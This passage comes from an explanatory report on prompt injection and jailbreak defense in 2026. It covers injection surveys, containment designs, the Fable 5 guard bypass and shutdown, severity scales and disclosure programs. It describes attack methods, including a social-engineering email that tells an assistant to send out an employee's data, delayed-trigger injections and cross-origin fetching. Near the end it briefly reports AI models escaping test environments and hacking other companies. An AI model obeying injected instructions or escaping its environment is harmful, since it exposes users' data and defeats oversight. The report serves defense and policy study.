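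Khodayari and colleagues collected 15,387 injections, including examples from two search engines for internet-connected machines. Only 13 were attempts to obtain secrets or the model's hidden instructions. More than half were meant to make the model produce garbage, such as a string of random numbers. About 4,100 were meant to protect personal information or copyrighted text, and about 1,500 to promote a product, a website or a job applicant. Website operators had placed 78% of the injections on their own sites, often to disrupt or deter AI programs that collect their content.

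Fifty-four templates accounted for 95% of the injections, so a short list of signatures would catch nearly all of them. The search method partly explains this result, because searching for known phrases finds only injections that contain them.

The researchers then gave 13 models pages containing 100 of the injections and asked for summaries. The models followed an injection in 81 of 5,200 runs, or 1.6%. The rate reached 8% when small models received the page as plain text, without the formatting that showed the instruction was hidden. In six runs, a model pointed out the injection and obeyed it anyway. The test covered only summaries, so it doesn't show how often an agent with access to email and payments would comply.

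Google also searched for known phrases, then had its Gemini model and human reviewers sort the matches. Most were pranks, attempts to influence search results, or attempts to control or keep out AI agents. The few attempts to steal data were cruder than attacks that researchers had published in 2025. Malicious injections rose by 32% between November 2025 and February 2026, but Google doesn't report the counts, so the rise may be from a very small number. Researchers at the security company Forcepoint found no sophisticated campaigns either, but they found the same templates on several sites and suspect organized tooling, according to Help Net Security's *Indirect prompt injection is taking hold in the wild*.

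Both scans miss emails, most pages behind a login and pages that sites show only to AI agents. They also miss injections that read like ordinary correspondence, which may be the most dangerous kind. OpenAI's *Designing AI agents to resist prompt injection* (2026) reports that the most effective real-world attacks increasingly resemble social engineering, which means deceiving people with a plausible story. It reproduces an email that outside researchers reported in 2025. The writer pretends to follow up on a meeting about a restructuring, asks for an employee's name and address to be sent to a "compliance validation system", and assures the assistant that it has full authorization. In testing, the attack worked half the time when the user asked for thorough research on the day's emails. A search for "ignore previous instructions" would probably miss such an email.

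OpenAI also says that attacks developed against ChatGPT most often try to pass secrets from a conversation to a third party, an aim Khodayari and colleagues rarely found. The difference probably comes from who wrote the injections. Website operators mostly wanted to interfere with crawlers, while OpenAI hears about attacks that people, including security researchers, designed for ChatGPT.

### Limiting what an injection can do

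According to OpenAI, guards that classify incoming text usually miss fully developed attacks of this kind, because recognizing one is as hard as recognizing a lie, often without the necessary context. The company therefore also limits the damage a deceived agent can do. It compares the agent to a customer service worker who may believe a false story but cannot refund more than a fixed amount. One limit on ChatGPT is Safe Url, which detects when it is about to send information from a conversation to a third party. ChatGPT then either shows the user the information and asks them to confirm, or blocks the transmission and tells the agent to find another way.

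Some researchers would make such limits the main defense. In CaMeL, a design that Debenedetti and colleagues published in 2025, a language model turns the user's request into a small program before the system reads any untrusted text. A second model, which cannot use tools, extracts information from emails and pages. The system labels each piece of information with its origin and checks the labels against rules before every tool call.

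If the bookshop's owner asks for a summary of the catalog, the program has no step that sends email, so the hidden line cannot make it send any. If the owner wants the summary sent to a colleague, a rule can require that the address come from the owner, not the catalog. The attacker could still make the summary false.

*Operationalizing CaMeL* (2025) argues that these checks make the design more resilient to unfamiliar injections, because it doesn't depend on matching known text. If the rules block an action, they block it from the first attempt, and the defender needs no attack feed. The paper considers it a weakness that the programs are written in a restricted form of Python, because Python's flexibility makes it difficult to guarantee where information can flow.

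Attackers have found a way around some simpler designs that fix the agent's plan in advance. Brodt and colleagues describe injections that tell the agent to act later, for example when the user next says thanks. The agent then acts in a later exchange, which the original plan doesn't cover.

The main objection to containment is that it makes agents less useful. A browser agent often cannot know its next step until it has read a page, as when it compares flights and books the best one. Sometimes the user wants it to follow instructions from someone else, such as an accountant's emailed list of documents to send. Rules strict enough to stop every injected action would block many such tasks or require the user's approval at each step, and users who are constantly asked for approval may stop reading the requests.

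OpenAI's *Introducing Lockdown Mode and Elevated Risk labels in ChatGPT* (2026) presents Lockdown Mode, the company's strictest setting, as an option for users with higher security needs. It was first offered to organizations, then extended to personal accounts in June 2026. The mode turns off the agent and the deep research feature, and limits browsing to saved copies of pages so that no request can carry data to an attacker's server. According to The Next Web's *OpenAI adds Lockdown Mode to ChatGPT to block data theft*, this removes most of what makes ChatGPT's agent and research features useful. Even with these limits, OpenAI acknowledges that an injection in a saved page or an uploaded file could still distort an answer, and it does not rule out leaks through apps that stay connected.

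Willison (2026), who coined the term "prompt injection", nevertheless welcomed Lockdown Mode. He has long warned against systems that combine private data, untrusted text and a way to send data out, and Lockdown Mode restricts the last of these. As milder precautions, OpenAI advised Atlas users to keep the agent logged out of websites where possible, give it specific tasks, and read its confirmation requests carefully before it bought something or sent an email.

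### Browser agents later in 2026

*Researchers Trick AI Browsers Into Leaking Credentials* (Mascellino, 2026) reports that six months after the December update, researchers at the security company LayerX tricked several AI browsers, including Atlas, into bypassing their safeguards. OpenAI had either missed this attack or not yet blocked it, though the report doesn't show how many others the loop had stopped. In July, *AI agent security* (Constantin, 2026) described four research teams that had broken AI agents within ten days, each in a different way. Their targets included Claude for Chrome, Anthropic's browser agent.

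Researchers at the University of Washington tested whether browser agents undermine the same-origin policy, a rule that since 1995 has kept one website from reading another's data. An agent can often read both sites, so an injection on one may get it to fetch data from the other. This attack was possible in four of the seven browsers they tested, according to Darinor's *The Same-Origin Policy Is Only as Strong as Your Browser Agent* (2026).

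OpenAI scheduled Atlas to stop working on August 9, 2026, and moved its browser agents into ChatGPT and its coding tool Codex, according to OpenAI's *Evolving Atlas into ChatGPT for browser-based agentic work*. The new desktop app has a built-in browser that can log into accounts and download files, and a separate browser runs on OpenAI's servers (Stan, 2026, *OpenAI is shutting down its ChatGPT Atlas browser*). The server-based browser should make it easier for OpenAI to record pages that carry attacks, because they load on its own machines. But an agent logged into a user's accounts is just as attractive a target in the new app as in Atlas.

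The models themselves seem to be getting better at resisting prompt injection, but it is unclear how much better they resist attacks that arrive through web pages. TechRepublic's *OpenAI’s GPT-5.6 Tests Show Prompt-Injection Gains and Agent Risks* (2026) reports that GPT-5.6 rarely failed against direct injections but failed more often when attacks came through tools and external content. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) calls GPT-6 Astra, released in September, "significantly more robust to prompt injections" than GPT-5.6 Sol, but it gives no figures and does not separate direct injections from those that come through tools and external content.

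## The Claude Fable 5 bypass of June 2026

Companies rarely publish when they learned of an attack and when they blocked it. Most of the dates are public for one bypass of Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 because the US government intervened. The model went offline within four days of its release and stayed offline for more than two weeks while Anthropic and the government reviewed the bypass and tested a fix.

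### From release to shutdown

Anthropic released Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, which use the same underlying model, on June 9, 2026. According to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), Mythos 5 finds and exploits software vulnerabilities better than any other model and all but the most skilled human experts. It has fewer safeguards than Fable 5, and Anthropic gave it only to a small number of trusted partners for defensive work. Fable 5 was open to the public, so Anthropic relied on a guard to keep the most dangerous of these abilities out of reach. In the month before the launch, it had moved staff from other teams to double the number of people working on this problem.

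Researchers at Amazon, a major investor in Anthropic, bypassed the guard and got Fable 5 to identify several software vulnerabilities and to write code showing how to exploit one of them. Axios' *How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable* reports that Amazon called administration officials about the bypass on the evening of Thursday, June 11. At least five other companies contacted senior officials that evening or the next morning. A source close to Anthropic said the company had told the government about the planned release several times and the government had not objected.

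Officials spent hours on Friday trying to persuade Anthropic to withdraw the model. A source at Anthropic told Axios that at 1 p.m. Eastern time the government gave the company 90 minutes to take both models down, citing a "national security threat" that it did not explain. At about 5:30 p.m., the White House sent a letter placing both models under export controls, which barred foreign nationals from using them even inside the United States. Anthropic had no reliable way to check users' nationality in real time, so it suspended access for everyone. Users lost access to Fable 5 by about 10 p.m.

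Anthropic could hardly have built, tested and released a new classifier within the 90 minutes, so the only way to meet the deadline was to switch the models off.

### Technical and institutional delay

The government lifted the controls on June 30, and Fable 5 returned on July 1 with a new classifier.

| Period | Length | Fable 5 | What took the time |
|---|---|---|---|
| June 9 to the evening of June 11 | Over two days | Online | Amazon found the bypass and told the government |
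| Evening of June 11 to 10 p.m. on June 12 | About a day | Online | Officials and Anthropic disagreed about withdrawing the model |
| June 12 to June 30 | 18 days | Offline | Anthropic and the government reviewed the evidence, and Anthropic trained a new classifier, which government researchers tested |
| June 30 to July 1 | One day | Offline | Anthropic restored access |

Even if the bypass worked from the moment of release, its exposure window lasted less than four days, excluding the time the model was offline and couldn't be attacked. The suspension closed the window completely, but it also blocked every legitimate request for 18 days, a false positive rate of 100%.

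Anthropic hasn't published the date on which the classifier was ready, so it is unclear how much of those 18 days it needed for technical work. Mythos 5 probably didn't need the new classifier, because its users were trusted partners whom Anthropic allowed to do much of the work that Fable 5's guard blocks. Yet the government approved Mythos 5's return only on June 26, and only for a set of US organizations. The two weeks before that approval were almost certainly institutional delay, meaning time spent on review and permission.

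For Fable 5, the two kinds of delay overlapped because Anthropic developed the classifier while working with the government. The upper end of Anthropic's 2025 estimate for its weapons guard was ten days. If the classifier took no longer than that, it was ready by June 22, and the remaining eight days or more were institutional delay. This is a rough guess, since some fixes to the weapons guard have taken longer than Anthropic hoped.

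The review also led to outside testing of the guard, which a faster private fix would have lacked. Researchers from the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of the US Department of Commerce, tested the guard before and after the change. Anthropic reports that they considered both versions "extraordinarily strong". If that is accurate, the government's testers thought well even of the version whose failure had prompted the shutdown.

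### How serious was the bypass?

The government's reasons are known mainly from unnamed sources. One official told Axios that the administration didn't consider other models national security threats because they did not surpass the level Mythos had set. The administration was apparently concerned that someone who got around Fable 5's guard could use Mythos. The official added that any model at Mythos's level would have to go through the administration so that the government could first harden its own systems.

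Another person familiar with the government's thinking criticized Anthropic's response more than the bypass. This person said that the company had dismissed the finding as isolated, and that the government would not have acted if Anthropic had moved to fix the problem or paused access.

Anthropic told officials that the bypass was relatively simple, that other models could do the same, and that it revealed no flaw in Fable 5's safety systems. It later published tests to support its claim about other models. Three less capable models (Claude Opus 4.8, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and the Chinese model Kimi K2.7) could identify the same vulnerabilities. Every model it tested, including the small Claude Haiku 4.5, could also write the same demonstration of the exploit.

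Katie Moussouris, who heads Luta Security, read the Amazon report at Anthropic's invitation. She told Axios that the government's response seemed "way out of line" with the report's contents, since Fable 5 had given the kind of help that defenders need from every AI model. Amazon declined to discuss the details, saying only that governments often ask for its advice on security risks.

Anthropic's tests are good evidence that these particular answers gave attackers little they couldn't get elsewhere, but weaker evidence about what else the bypass could have produced. Finding out would require trying it on vulnerabilities that only the model behind Fable 5 and Mythos 5 can find, and Anthropic doesn't report such a test. It states that the bypass exposed no abilities unique to Mythos, but the published comparison covers only the vulnerabilities in Amazon's report. Anthropic also doesn't report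 how much help the weaker models received, which matters because a model can find a flaw much more easily when it has been pointed to the right piece of code.

The government has not publicly identified any dangerous answer that the bypass produced, which is a larger gap in its case. On the public evidence, the bypass was minor. Officials may still have had reason to worry that Anthropic was too quick to call it minor, since on June 12 nobody could have known how far the technique would go.

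### The safety margin

Anthropic argues that the bypass was minor partly because the guard has a wide safety margin, meaning that it blocks probably harmless requests out of caution and allows only those that look clearly safe.

The bookshop's guard could have a safety margin too. It exists to protect endings, but the owner could make it block every question about the second half of a novel. Some customers would be annoyed when the chatbot refused to tell them whether chapter twenty is set in Venice. But a customer who got a slightly misleading question past the guard would probably learn where the chapter is set, not who the murderer was.

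Suppose the guard scores requests from 0 to 1 for danger, and all the harmful ones score at least 0.7. If the guard blocks everything from 0.7 up, a disguise that lowers the score by 0.05 lets some harmful requests through. If it blocks everything from 0.4 up, the same disguise lets through only requests that originally scored between 0.4 and 0.45, all of them harmless. To get a harmful answer, the attacker now needs a disguise that lowers the score by more than 0.3. However, the guard also blocks every ordinary request that scores between 0.4 and 0.7.

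A margin helps much less against a disguise that makes even the most dangerous request look innocent. Anthropic therefore distinguishes three kinds of jailbreak: minor ones, which mostly reach only into the margin; narrow harmful ones, which unlock one dangerous behavior; and universal ones. It considers all the Fable 5 jailbreaks reported by June 30 minor.

In early July, Anthropic published a list of what the guard should block. It divides cybersecurity requests into four groups:

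- Prohibited uses, such as writing ransomware or sabotaging a power grid, help attackers far more than defenders. The guard should block all of them.
- High-risk dual uses, such as developing exploits or breaking into a network to test its security, are part of many security professionals' jobs. The guard should block these too, until Anthropic has better ways to limit them to people it trusts.
- Low-risk dual uses include finding vulnerabilities that other models can already find. Anthropic expects to allow many of these requests, but the safety margin still catches a large fraction.
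- Benign uses, such as debugging or fixing known vulnerabilities, should get through, though the guard sometimes blocks them by mistake.

Vulnerability finding appears in two of these groups, depending on whether other widely available models could find the same flaw. A guard can't easily determine this from the request alone, because someone who asks for a review of a program doesn't yet know what flaws it contains. A wide margin avoids some of these judgments by blocking requests whose results might have been harmless.

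The exploit code is harder to reconcile with the safety margin. Anthropic classes exploit development as high-risk and, unlike with vulnerability finding, makes no exception for what weaker models can do. By that standard, the guard failed at least once, even if the code was of little use to an attacker.

### What the new classifier fixed

The new classifier blocks the technique in Amazon's report in over 99% of cases. In the remaining cases, according to Anthropic, the model may give some information, but not enough detail to help an attacker. The limit on detail matters because attackers can try again. If each attempt independently had a 1% chance of success, an attacker would have an even chance of getting through within 69 attempts. However, the staff and software that look for patterns of misuse might detect that many similar requests.

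As a trade-off, the classifier flags more harmless requests during routine coding and debugging. Anthropic gives no figure for the increase, so outsiders cannot weigh it against the 99%. The company plans to reduce these errors by refining the classifier.

Anthropic notifies flagged users and passes their requests to Opus 4.8, so a wrongly flagged user gets more than a refusal. But Opus 4.8 is also one of the models that could find the vulnerabilities in Amazon's report. Unless its own safeguards intervene, it might give the person who made the original request much the same answer. This fits Anthropic's position that the answers were never dangerous. It also suggests that the fix did more to restore the safety margin, and perhaps the government's confidence, than to keep anything from attackers.

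The 99% figure is also weak evidence that the classifier would block the next jailbreak, because Anthropic reported how well it blocked the same technique it was trained to block. In the Rapid Response benchmark, the retrained guard did worse on unseen variants, even though they closely resembled attacks it had seen. A jailbreak based on a different idea could get past the new classifier as easily as it could get past the old one.

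Anthropic thinks it is probably impossible to make any model fully resistant to jailbreaks. It expects people to find many minor ones and some narrow harmful ones, and hopes that it and its partners will find the major ones first. By June 30 nobody had discovered a universal jailbreak of Fable 5. *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026) reports that the model's safeguards also held in independent tests published in July.

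### A scale for jailbreaks

In June, the government and Anthropic had no agreed way to describe how severe a jailbreak was. Anthropic then began drafting the Cyber Jailbreak Severity (CJS) scale with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and other partners. The draft scores a jailbreak on four axes.

| Axis | What it measures | Low score | High score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Capability gain | How far the jailbreak takes an attacker beyond existing tools | Available tools or weaker models do as well | The output is at expert level or greatly speeds up experts |
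| Breadth | How many tasks or targets it works on | It works on a single vulnerability | It works on many kinds of attack |
| Ease of weaponization | How much effort turns the technique into an attack | It needs skilled prompting and many retries | It works on the first or second try |
| Discoverability | How easily an attacker can get hold of the technique | It takes months of specialist work, or a trusted reporter keeps it secret | It is already public |

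Adding the scores gives a level from CJS-0 (informational) through low, medium and high to CJS-4 (critical). Each level is meant to be several times more serious than the one below. If the capability gain is zero, the scoring stops and the jailbreak is CJS-0, however broad or easy it is. Otherwise, Anthropic cannot lower the calculated level but can raise it, for example if the jailbreak has exposed a critical flaw in widely used software or if a fix will take a long time.

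If Anthropic is right that weaker models could do everything in Amazon's report, the capability gain was zero and the bypass was CJS-0. An official who thought it opened a way to Mythos's abilities would have scored capability gain much higher. The scale would have narrowed this disagreement, without resolving it, to the testable question of what the technique gets out of Fable 5 that an attacker couldn't get elsewhere.

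Anthropic illustrates the importance of this comparison with Log4Shell, a flaw in widely used logging software that let attackers run their own code on other people's servers. The flaw became public in December 2021. In all three of Anthropic's hypothetical examples, a jailbroken model discovers the flaw. Two are set at that time and assume that no other tool could find it, so the jailbreak counts as more severe. The third is set today, when every vulnerability scanner detects Log4Shell, so the capability gain is zero and the level falls to CJS-0.

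Software vulnerabilities have long been scored from 0 to 10 under the Common Vulnerability Scoring System (CVSS). Resilient Cyber's *Do We Need a CVSS for AI Jailbreaks?* draws lessons from CVSS for scoring jailbreaks. One difference is that a CVSS base score describes the flaw itself and doesn't change when better tools appear, so Log4Shell's base score is still 10.

The falling score makes sense for deciding which jailbreak to fix first, since blocking an answer that everyone can get elsewhere achieves little. It also gives developers a reason to narrow the safety margin as other tools improve, which would reduce false positives. But a low score doesn't mean the answer is harmless. If four companies' models can all be jailbroken to find the same unpatched flaw, each company can cite the other three to score its own jailbreak as CJS-0, while attackers have four ways to find the flaw.

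Scoring discoverability has a similar weakness. According to SecurityBrief UK, the axis separates techniques that are public, those that ordinary red-teaming would find, and those that take specialist work and stay confidential. A secret jailbreak therefore scores lower than the same jailbreak after publication. This is reasonable if only a trusted reporter knows the jailbreak, but the developer can't be sure of that, because several people may find it independently, as happens in 0DIN's bounty program.

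By November, the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body that includes Anthropic and several of its competitors, had taken up the idea and proposed a rating system in the style of CVSS (Ferreira, 2026, *New framework grades AI jailbreaks across capability gains*). It grades jailbreaks by capability gain, scope and ease of deployment, which closely match three of Anthropic's axes. The clearest difference is who proposed the scale. Anthropic was one side of the June dispute, and its draft gave decisive weight to the argument it had just made there. The Forum represents more companies, but all of them would prefer low scores for jailbreaks of their own models.

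### How severity affects speed

Anthropic intends to use the severity level to decide how quickly to respond. For the most severe jailbreaks, such as one being used to cause devastating damage to power grids or banks, it promises to begin deploying preliminary measures as soon as it confirms the severity. It is also setting up a team to watch its main channels for jailbreak reports around the clock.

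Constant monitoring can save many hours. If staff read reports only from nine to five on weekdays, a report that arrives at a random time waits about 15 hours on average, and one that arrives on Friday evening can wait 64 hours. Building a new classifier can take much less time than that. However, the new team does not shorten the time before somebody sends a report.

Anthropic's promise of an immediate response also applies only after it has confirmed the severity, and the June dispute was about severity. In *AI Jailbreak Disclosure Is Broken. Here’s How to Fix It*, Gleave complains that AI companies contest the severity of reported jailbreaks and set the timetable for fixes alone. A common scale would make it easier for a reporter to object to a low score, but the developer would still decide when to act.

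To shorten the institutional delay, Anthropic has offered the government earlier access to its most capable models and their safeguards, so that officials can test both before release. It will also notify the government of significant jailbreaks and share the resulting fixes for independent testing. If officials already know how a guard works, they may need less than 18 days to judge a change to it. However, releases may now have to wait for tests that Anthropic could previously skip.

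### Holding back new models

On November 30, five months after Fable 5's return, Anthropic's chief executive published the essay *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026). In a passage quoted in *Anthropic announces six-week delay for latest frontier model to address security* (Johnson, 2026), Amodei writes that Anthropic recently paused the general release of new frontier models until it can improve its misuse classifiers, which it had found were "not yet at the standard that we believe more capable models require". The pause has delayed some launches.

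Anthropic is also delaying the training of its latest model by at least six weeks. This is a separate decision, although some news reports merged the two. Ortutay (2026) reports in *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns* that the delay is meant to improve security and alignment, and that no specific incident prompted it.

An unreleased model has no public exposure window, just as Fable 5 had none while it was offline. Delaying a release is less disruptive than taking a model offline, because nobody depends on the model yet. But during the delay Anthropic doesn't see the attacks that a public release attracts, so it has to improve the guard with attacks from red teams, bounty hunters and users of its older models.

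The pause suggests Anthropic doesn't expect fast updates to make up for a weak guard on its most capable models. An attacker may need fewer answers from a more capable model to do the same damage, which leaves less time for a fix. If the attacker needs five answers instead of fifty, the fix has to come ten times sooner, and at some point no update can be fast enough.

Amodei also wants legislation that could block the training or deployment of models above certain capability levels unless their safety and security have improved to match. He suggests a federal center could decide when a pause is necessary. In June, by contrast, the government stopped a model that was already in use after a day of argument, using export controls that one person described to Axios as "a de-facto licensing regime". Johnson reports that Amodei would rather slow AI development by pausing training than by limiting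 computing power, because pauses give companies a reason to build safer technology. A pause on releases gives Anthropic a similar reason to improve its classifiers, since it can't sell the new models widely until it does.

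## How attacks are reported and shared between AI companies

Researchers at Amazon, not Anthropic, found the Fable 5 bypass. People who find jailbreaks often work outside the company that has to fix them. A jailbreak may also work on other companies' models, and those companies can block it sooner if someone tells them about it.

### Jailbreaks that work on several models

A jailbreak transfers if it works on models other than the one it was developed on. *JailBound* (2026) tuned attacks on Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct, an open-weight model from Alibaba, and tested them unchanged on other models. About one in five worked on Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5, three in ten on OpenAI's GPT-4.1, and more than a third on Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro. On five small open-weight models, between 41% and 56% worked. A smaller Qwen model was no more vulnerable than the other small models, so a company can't dismiss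 a jailbreak just because it was written for an unrelated model. All three commercial models have successors that may resist better, but a real attacker could adapt the attacks to each target.

Jailbreaks that transfer from open models to closed ones are especially useful to attackers. *Exploring and Developing a Pre-Model Safeguard with Draft Models* (2026) points out that attackers can develop a jailbreak privately on a downloaded model and then try it on a commercial one. The provider then has fewer attempts to record.

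A simple model shows how much time sharing could save. Suppose n companies' models have the same weakness, and each company working alone would take D days on average to notice a jailbreak that exploits it. If they notice independently, and each is equally likely to do so on any day, the first of them notices after D/n days on average. Let S be the time it takes to tell the others and F the time each company needs for a fix. Sharing then shortens the average exposure window from D + F to about

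D/n + S + F.

With six companies, D = 30, S = 2 and F = 3, the window falls from 33 days to 10, but only for jailbreaks that work on all six companies' models. If 30% of the jailbreaks a company faces work on all six, its average window falls only to about 26 days.

AI companies may learn of an attack from the same source. A jailbreak posted on a popular forum, for example, reaches all of them at about the same time, so they gain nothing by sharing it. Sharing helps most with attacks that only one company knows about, such as those found through its private bounty program. The other companies may not need much information about these attacks, since a single example was enough to block most attacks of the same form in the Rapid Response benchmark.

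### The Frontier Model Forum's exchange

In March 2025 the members of the Frontier Model Forum signed a voluntary agreement to share such information. The members are Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI. According to the Frontier Model Forum's *FMF Announces First-Of-Its-Kind Information-Sharing Agreement*, the agreement is limited to major risks to national security and public safety, including advanced cyberattacks and chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. It covers three categories:

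- Vulnerabilities, such as jailbreaks and ways to poison a model's training data.
- Threats, meaning attempts to gain access to models or manipulate them, with information about who is behind them and how they work.
- Capabilities of concern, meaning things a model can do that could cause large-scale harm, such as helping to develop weapons.

The Frontier Model Forum's *FMF Information-Sharing of Frontier AI Threats and Vulnerabilities*, a February 2026 update, reports that members have shared information ranging from "jailbreak repositories" to improved safety protocols. The Forum has also used the exchange to prepare guidance and test datasets for biology and cybersecurity prompts that could have a harmless or harmful purpose. Such datasets could help companies test their guards for false positives.

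The Frontier Model Forum's May 2026 brief, *Information Sharing, Incident Reporting, and Incident Response for Frontier AI Risks*, says that members may use the information they receive only for safety and security. One permitted use is generating synthetic training data to fix known safety gaps, so a company could apply proliferation to a jailbreak that a competitor found.

The Forum calls the first year's results "promising" and credits the exchange with concrete improvements at member companies. It doesn't publish how many jailbreaks members have shared, how soon after discovery they shared them, or whether a recipient has ever blocked an attack before anyone used it. Outsiders therefore can't estimate S or tell whether the exchange has shortened anyone's exposure window.

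*FLARE-AI* (Longpre, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) surveyed twelve systems for reporting AI flaws and found little evidence that developers pass the reports they receive on to competitors. This is consistent with the Forum's account, since a confidential exchange would leave little public evidence even if members used it daily.

Sharing also doesn't settle disagreements about how serious an attack is. Amazon and Anthropic both belonged to the Forum in June 2026, but that didn't prevent the dispute over Fable 5.

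### Sharing, reporting and response

The May brief distinguishes information sharing from incident reporting and incident response. If the bookshop tells other bookshops about the play with the librarian, it is sharing information. Sharing is usually voluntary and continuous, and every participant can give and receive information. If the chatbot reveals the ending of an unpublished novel and the shop has to notify a regulator, the notice is an incident report. A specific event triggers the report, which goes in one direction and is usually required by law. Incident response means containing the damage and recovering, for example by taking the chatbot offline and updating its guard.

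The Frontier Model Forum told a government workshop that it takes no part in mandatory incident reporting. It wants to keep sharing between companies separate from mandatory reporting because companies would share less if telling a competitor about a jailbreak could create a duty to report it to the government. It also warns that short deadlines can produce unreliable reports, and that requiring reports doesn't give anyone the staff to act on them.

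The Forum's members would be subject to any reporting rules, so they have an interest in keeping those rules narrow. Still, the argument is plausible for jailbreaks, because a company can easily keep quiet about one that its own red team finds. A report to a regulator also doesn't shorten other companies' exposure windows unless the regulator passes it on.

### The SAFE proposal

A second exchange would be open to many more organizations. In July 2026 the chip company NVIDIA launched the Open Secure AI Alliance, which has more than 120 members and develops open security tools for AI. On August 4 the alliance published a draft for the Shared AI Findings Exchange (SAFE), written by contributors from NVIDIA, Cisco, CrowdStrike, Hugging Face, Red Hat and other members. The Linux Foundation's *Proposing the SAFE Working Group* (2026) compares SAFE to NASA's Aviation Safety Reporting System, a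 confidential, voluntary system that helps the aviation industry learn about safety problems.

SAFE is meant for companies that develop or use AI, their customers, cloud and tool providers, independent researchers and operators of critical infrastructure. Government agencies could take part only as "non-controlling observers", according to Axios' *Tech companies propose tracking rogue AI agents* (2026). Members would report when an AI system exploits someone else's computers without authorization, breaches confidential information, or keeps probing a live system after its operator suspects it has no permission. They would also report certain near misses. An injection that made an agent leak private email would probably qualify for reporting, but a jailbreak that only produced dangerous text apparently would not.

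Members would have to tell affected organizations as soon as possible and send SAFE a confidential report within four business days. A preliminary public report would follow within 30 days where appropriate, and an update on the fix within 90 days. The draft would also require members to tell customers about a credible data exposure within 72 hours, Cybersecurity Dive reports.

These deadlines are too long for SAFE to work as an attack feed. Four business days can mean six calendar days, while the average phishing attack that Oest and colleagues measured lasted 21 hours. SAFE could still help against later attacks by showing which protections keep failing. Virtualization & Cloud Review's *NVIDIA-Founded Open Secure AI Alliance Moves to Linux Foundation* (2026) lists recommendations SAFE might make, such as blocking an agent's network connections by default and stopping it automatically when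 the limits of its task are unclear. These protections don't depend on recognizing a particular attack. SAFE might also publish detection rules and reusable tests.

Near misses may be the most useful reports. Jacob Krell of the security company Suzu Labs says nobody publishes cases in which an agent probes a boundary and fails, although others running similar systems could learn from them (Muncaster, 2026, *NVIDIA Group Proposes SAFE Initiative for Agentic Threat Intel Sharing*). He adds that agents' failures often have no signature to match and no patch to issue.

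SAFE is still only a proposal. NVIDIA handed the Open Secure AI Alliance to the Linux Foundation on September 2, and the alliance's website after the move, *AI security has to be built in the open*, still invites comments on the draft. The draft offers companies no legal protection for what they disclose. An NVIDIA security executive told Axios that there had been "very little pushback", but it is easier for companies to agree with a draft than to report their own failures.

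OpenAI and Anthropic are not members of the alliance, according to The Stack's *Nvidia moves open security alliance to Linux Foundation*. Their absence matters because the proposal followed incidents in which their models escaped test environments and hacked other companies. Hugging Face, one of the companies that OpenAI's models hacked, then helped draft SAFE.

### Reports from independent researchers

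An independent researcher who finds a jailbreak usually has to approach each developer separately. Rich Barton-Cooper, a research manager at MATS, and Adam Gleave, who heads the AI safety nonprofit FAR.AI, argued in August 2026 that the available channels are inadequate. They said that only OpenAI and Anthropic among the leading developers have a concrete route for reporting jailbreaks. For weapons-related jailbreaks, that route is a bounty program. The researcher must be accepted into the program, sign a nondisclosure agreement and let the company grade the finding by criteria the researcher can't see.

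Google DeepMind, Meta and SpaceXAI (formerly xAI) exclude jailbreaks from any disclosure programs they have. In October 2025 Barton-Cooper emailed SpaceXAI's safety address about a universal jailbreak, with redacted evidence that the model had given step-by-step instructions for a chemical weapon. He received only an automated reply.

The problem extends beyond the leading developers. *Measuring the Vulnerability Disclosure Policies of AI Vendors* (2025) found that 44% of vendors' policies didn't mention AI flaws. Another 39% either rejected reports about AI or had no way to receive them. Only 16% specified which AI problems they accepted, and jailbreaks were among the problems vendors seldom included.

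Researchers who do find a channel can face long forms. The ones that Longpre and colleagues compared had between 7 and 53 fields, and only three of the twelve systems allowed anonymous reports. Most forms asked for the model's name but not its version or how the reporter had accessed it, and developers need both details to reproduce a flaw. Only two asked whether the reporter had published the flaw or was about to, which helps determine how urgent the fix is.

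The nondisclosure terms most directly affect other AI companies, which might not be warned about jailbreaks that also work on their models. Anthropic's program forbids participants to discuss even resolved jailbreaks elsewhere without its consent, and OpenAI's agreement covers all prompts, answers and findings. Barton-Cooper and Gleave consider it unclear whether someone who signs may warn a second company whose model has the same weakness. The company that receives the report could share the jailbreak through the Forum, but it doesn't have to, and some companies, such as SpaceXAI, aren't members.

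Some secrecy is necessary, since publishing a working jailbreak before the fix would give it to attackers. But a nondisclosure agreement with no end date also hides how long the fix took. Some researchers refuse to sign one, and instead post their jailbreaks on social media, where attackers and the affected companies see them at the same time.

Barton-Cooper and Gleave also object that developers grade the severity of jailbreaks of their own models. A developer that advertises its safeguards has a reason to call a successful attack minor. Barton-Cooper and Gleave do welcome the shared severity scale that Anthropic began drafting after the Fable 5 dispute.

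### How the companies respond

Google argues that a disclosure program is the wrong tool because fixing jailbreaks "requires long-term, cross-disciplinary efforts". It relies instead on the reporting functions in its products. Barton-Cooper and Gleave tried these functions and found that a user can mark an answer as unsafe but can't describe the method that produced it, and gets no acknowledgment. On a separate form for legal complaints, Google states that it may take no action.

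They also dispute Google's premise, because some defenses can block a whole class of jailbreaks given a few examples. Sangfor's updates, which took about a day or less once staff began confirming a threat, support this view. Google has a point if it means making models resistant to jailbreaks in general, which nobody has managed. Even Anthropic took longer than it had hoped to fix some universal jailbreaks. But a slow fix is a poor reason to refuse reports, because a company that knows about a jailbreak can watch for it and suspend accounts that use it while its engineers work on the fix.

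According to Longpre and colleagues, Google's vulnerability program accepts reports of three of the four kinds of prompt attack it defines, and refers harmful content to other channels. Google thus seems to treat the theft of a user's data as a security flaw, but dangerous instructions from a model as a content problem.

Anthropic has opened a less restrictive channel for reporting cybersecurity jailbreaks of Fable 5. Anyone can use it without signing a nondisclosure agreement, publish the finding after agreeing on the timing with Anthropic, and report the same jailbreak to other affected companies. Anthropic pays nothing for these reports and has kept the stricter terms for weapons-related jailbreaks. Barton-Cooper and Gleave attribute the difference to the pressure Anthropic was under after the government's intervention. Another possible reason is that a report on a biological weapons jailbreak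 may contain dangerous instructions, which no software update can make harmless. That would justify keeping the model's answers secret, but not forbidding a researcher to warn another developer.

Companies may also have a legal reason to ignore reports. If a jailbreak later contributes to harm, a record that the company knew about it could help victims prove negligence. Barton-Cooper and Gleave suggest that this may explain some of the silence, though they have no direct evidence.

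### Proposals for a clearinghouse

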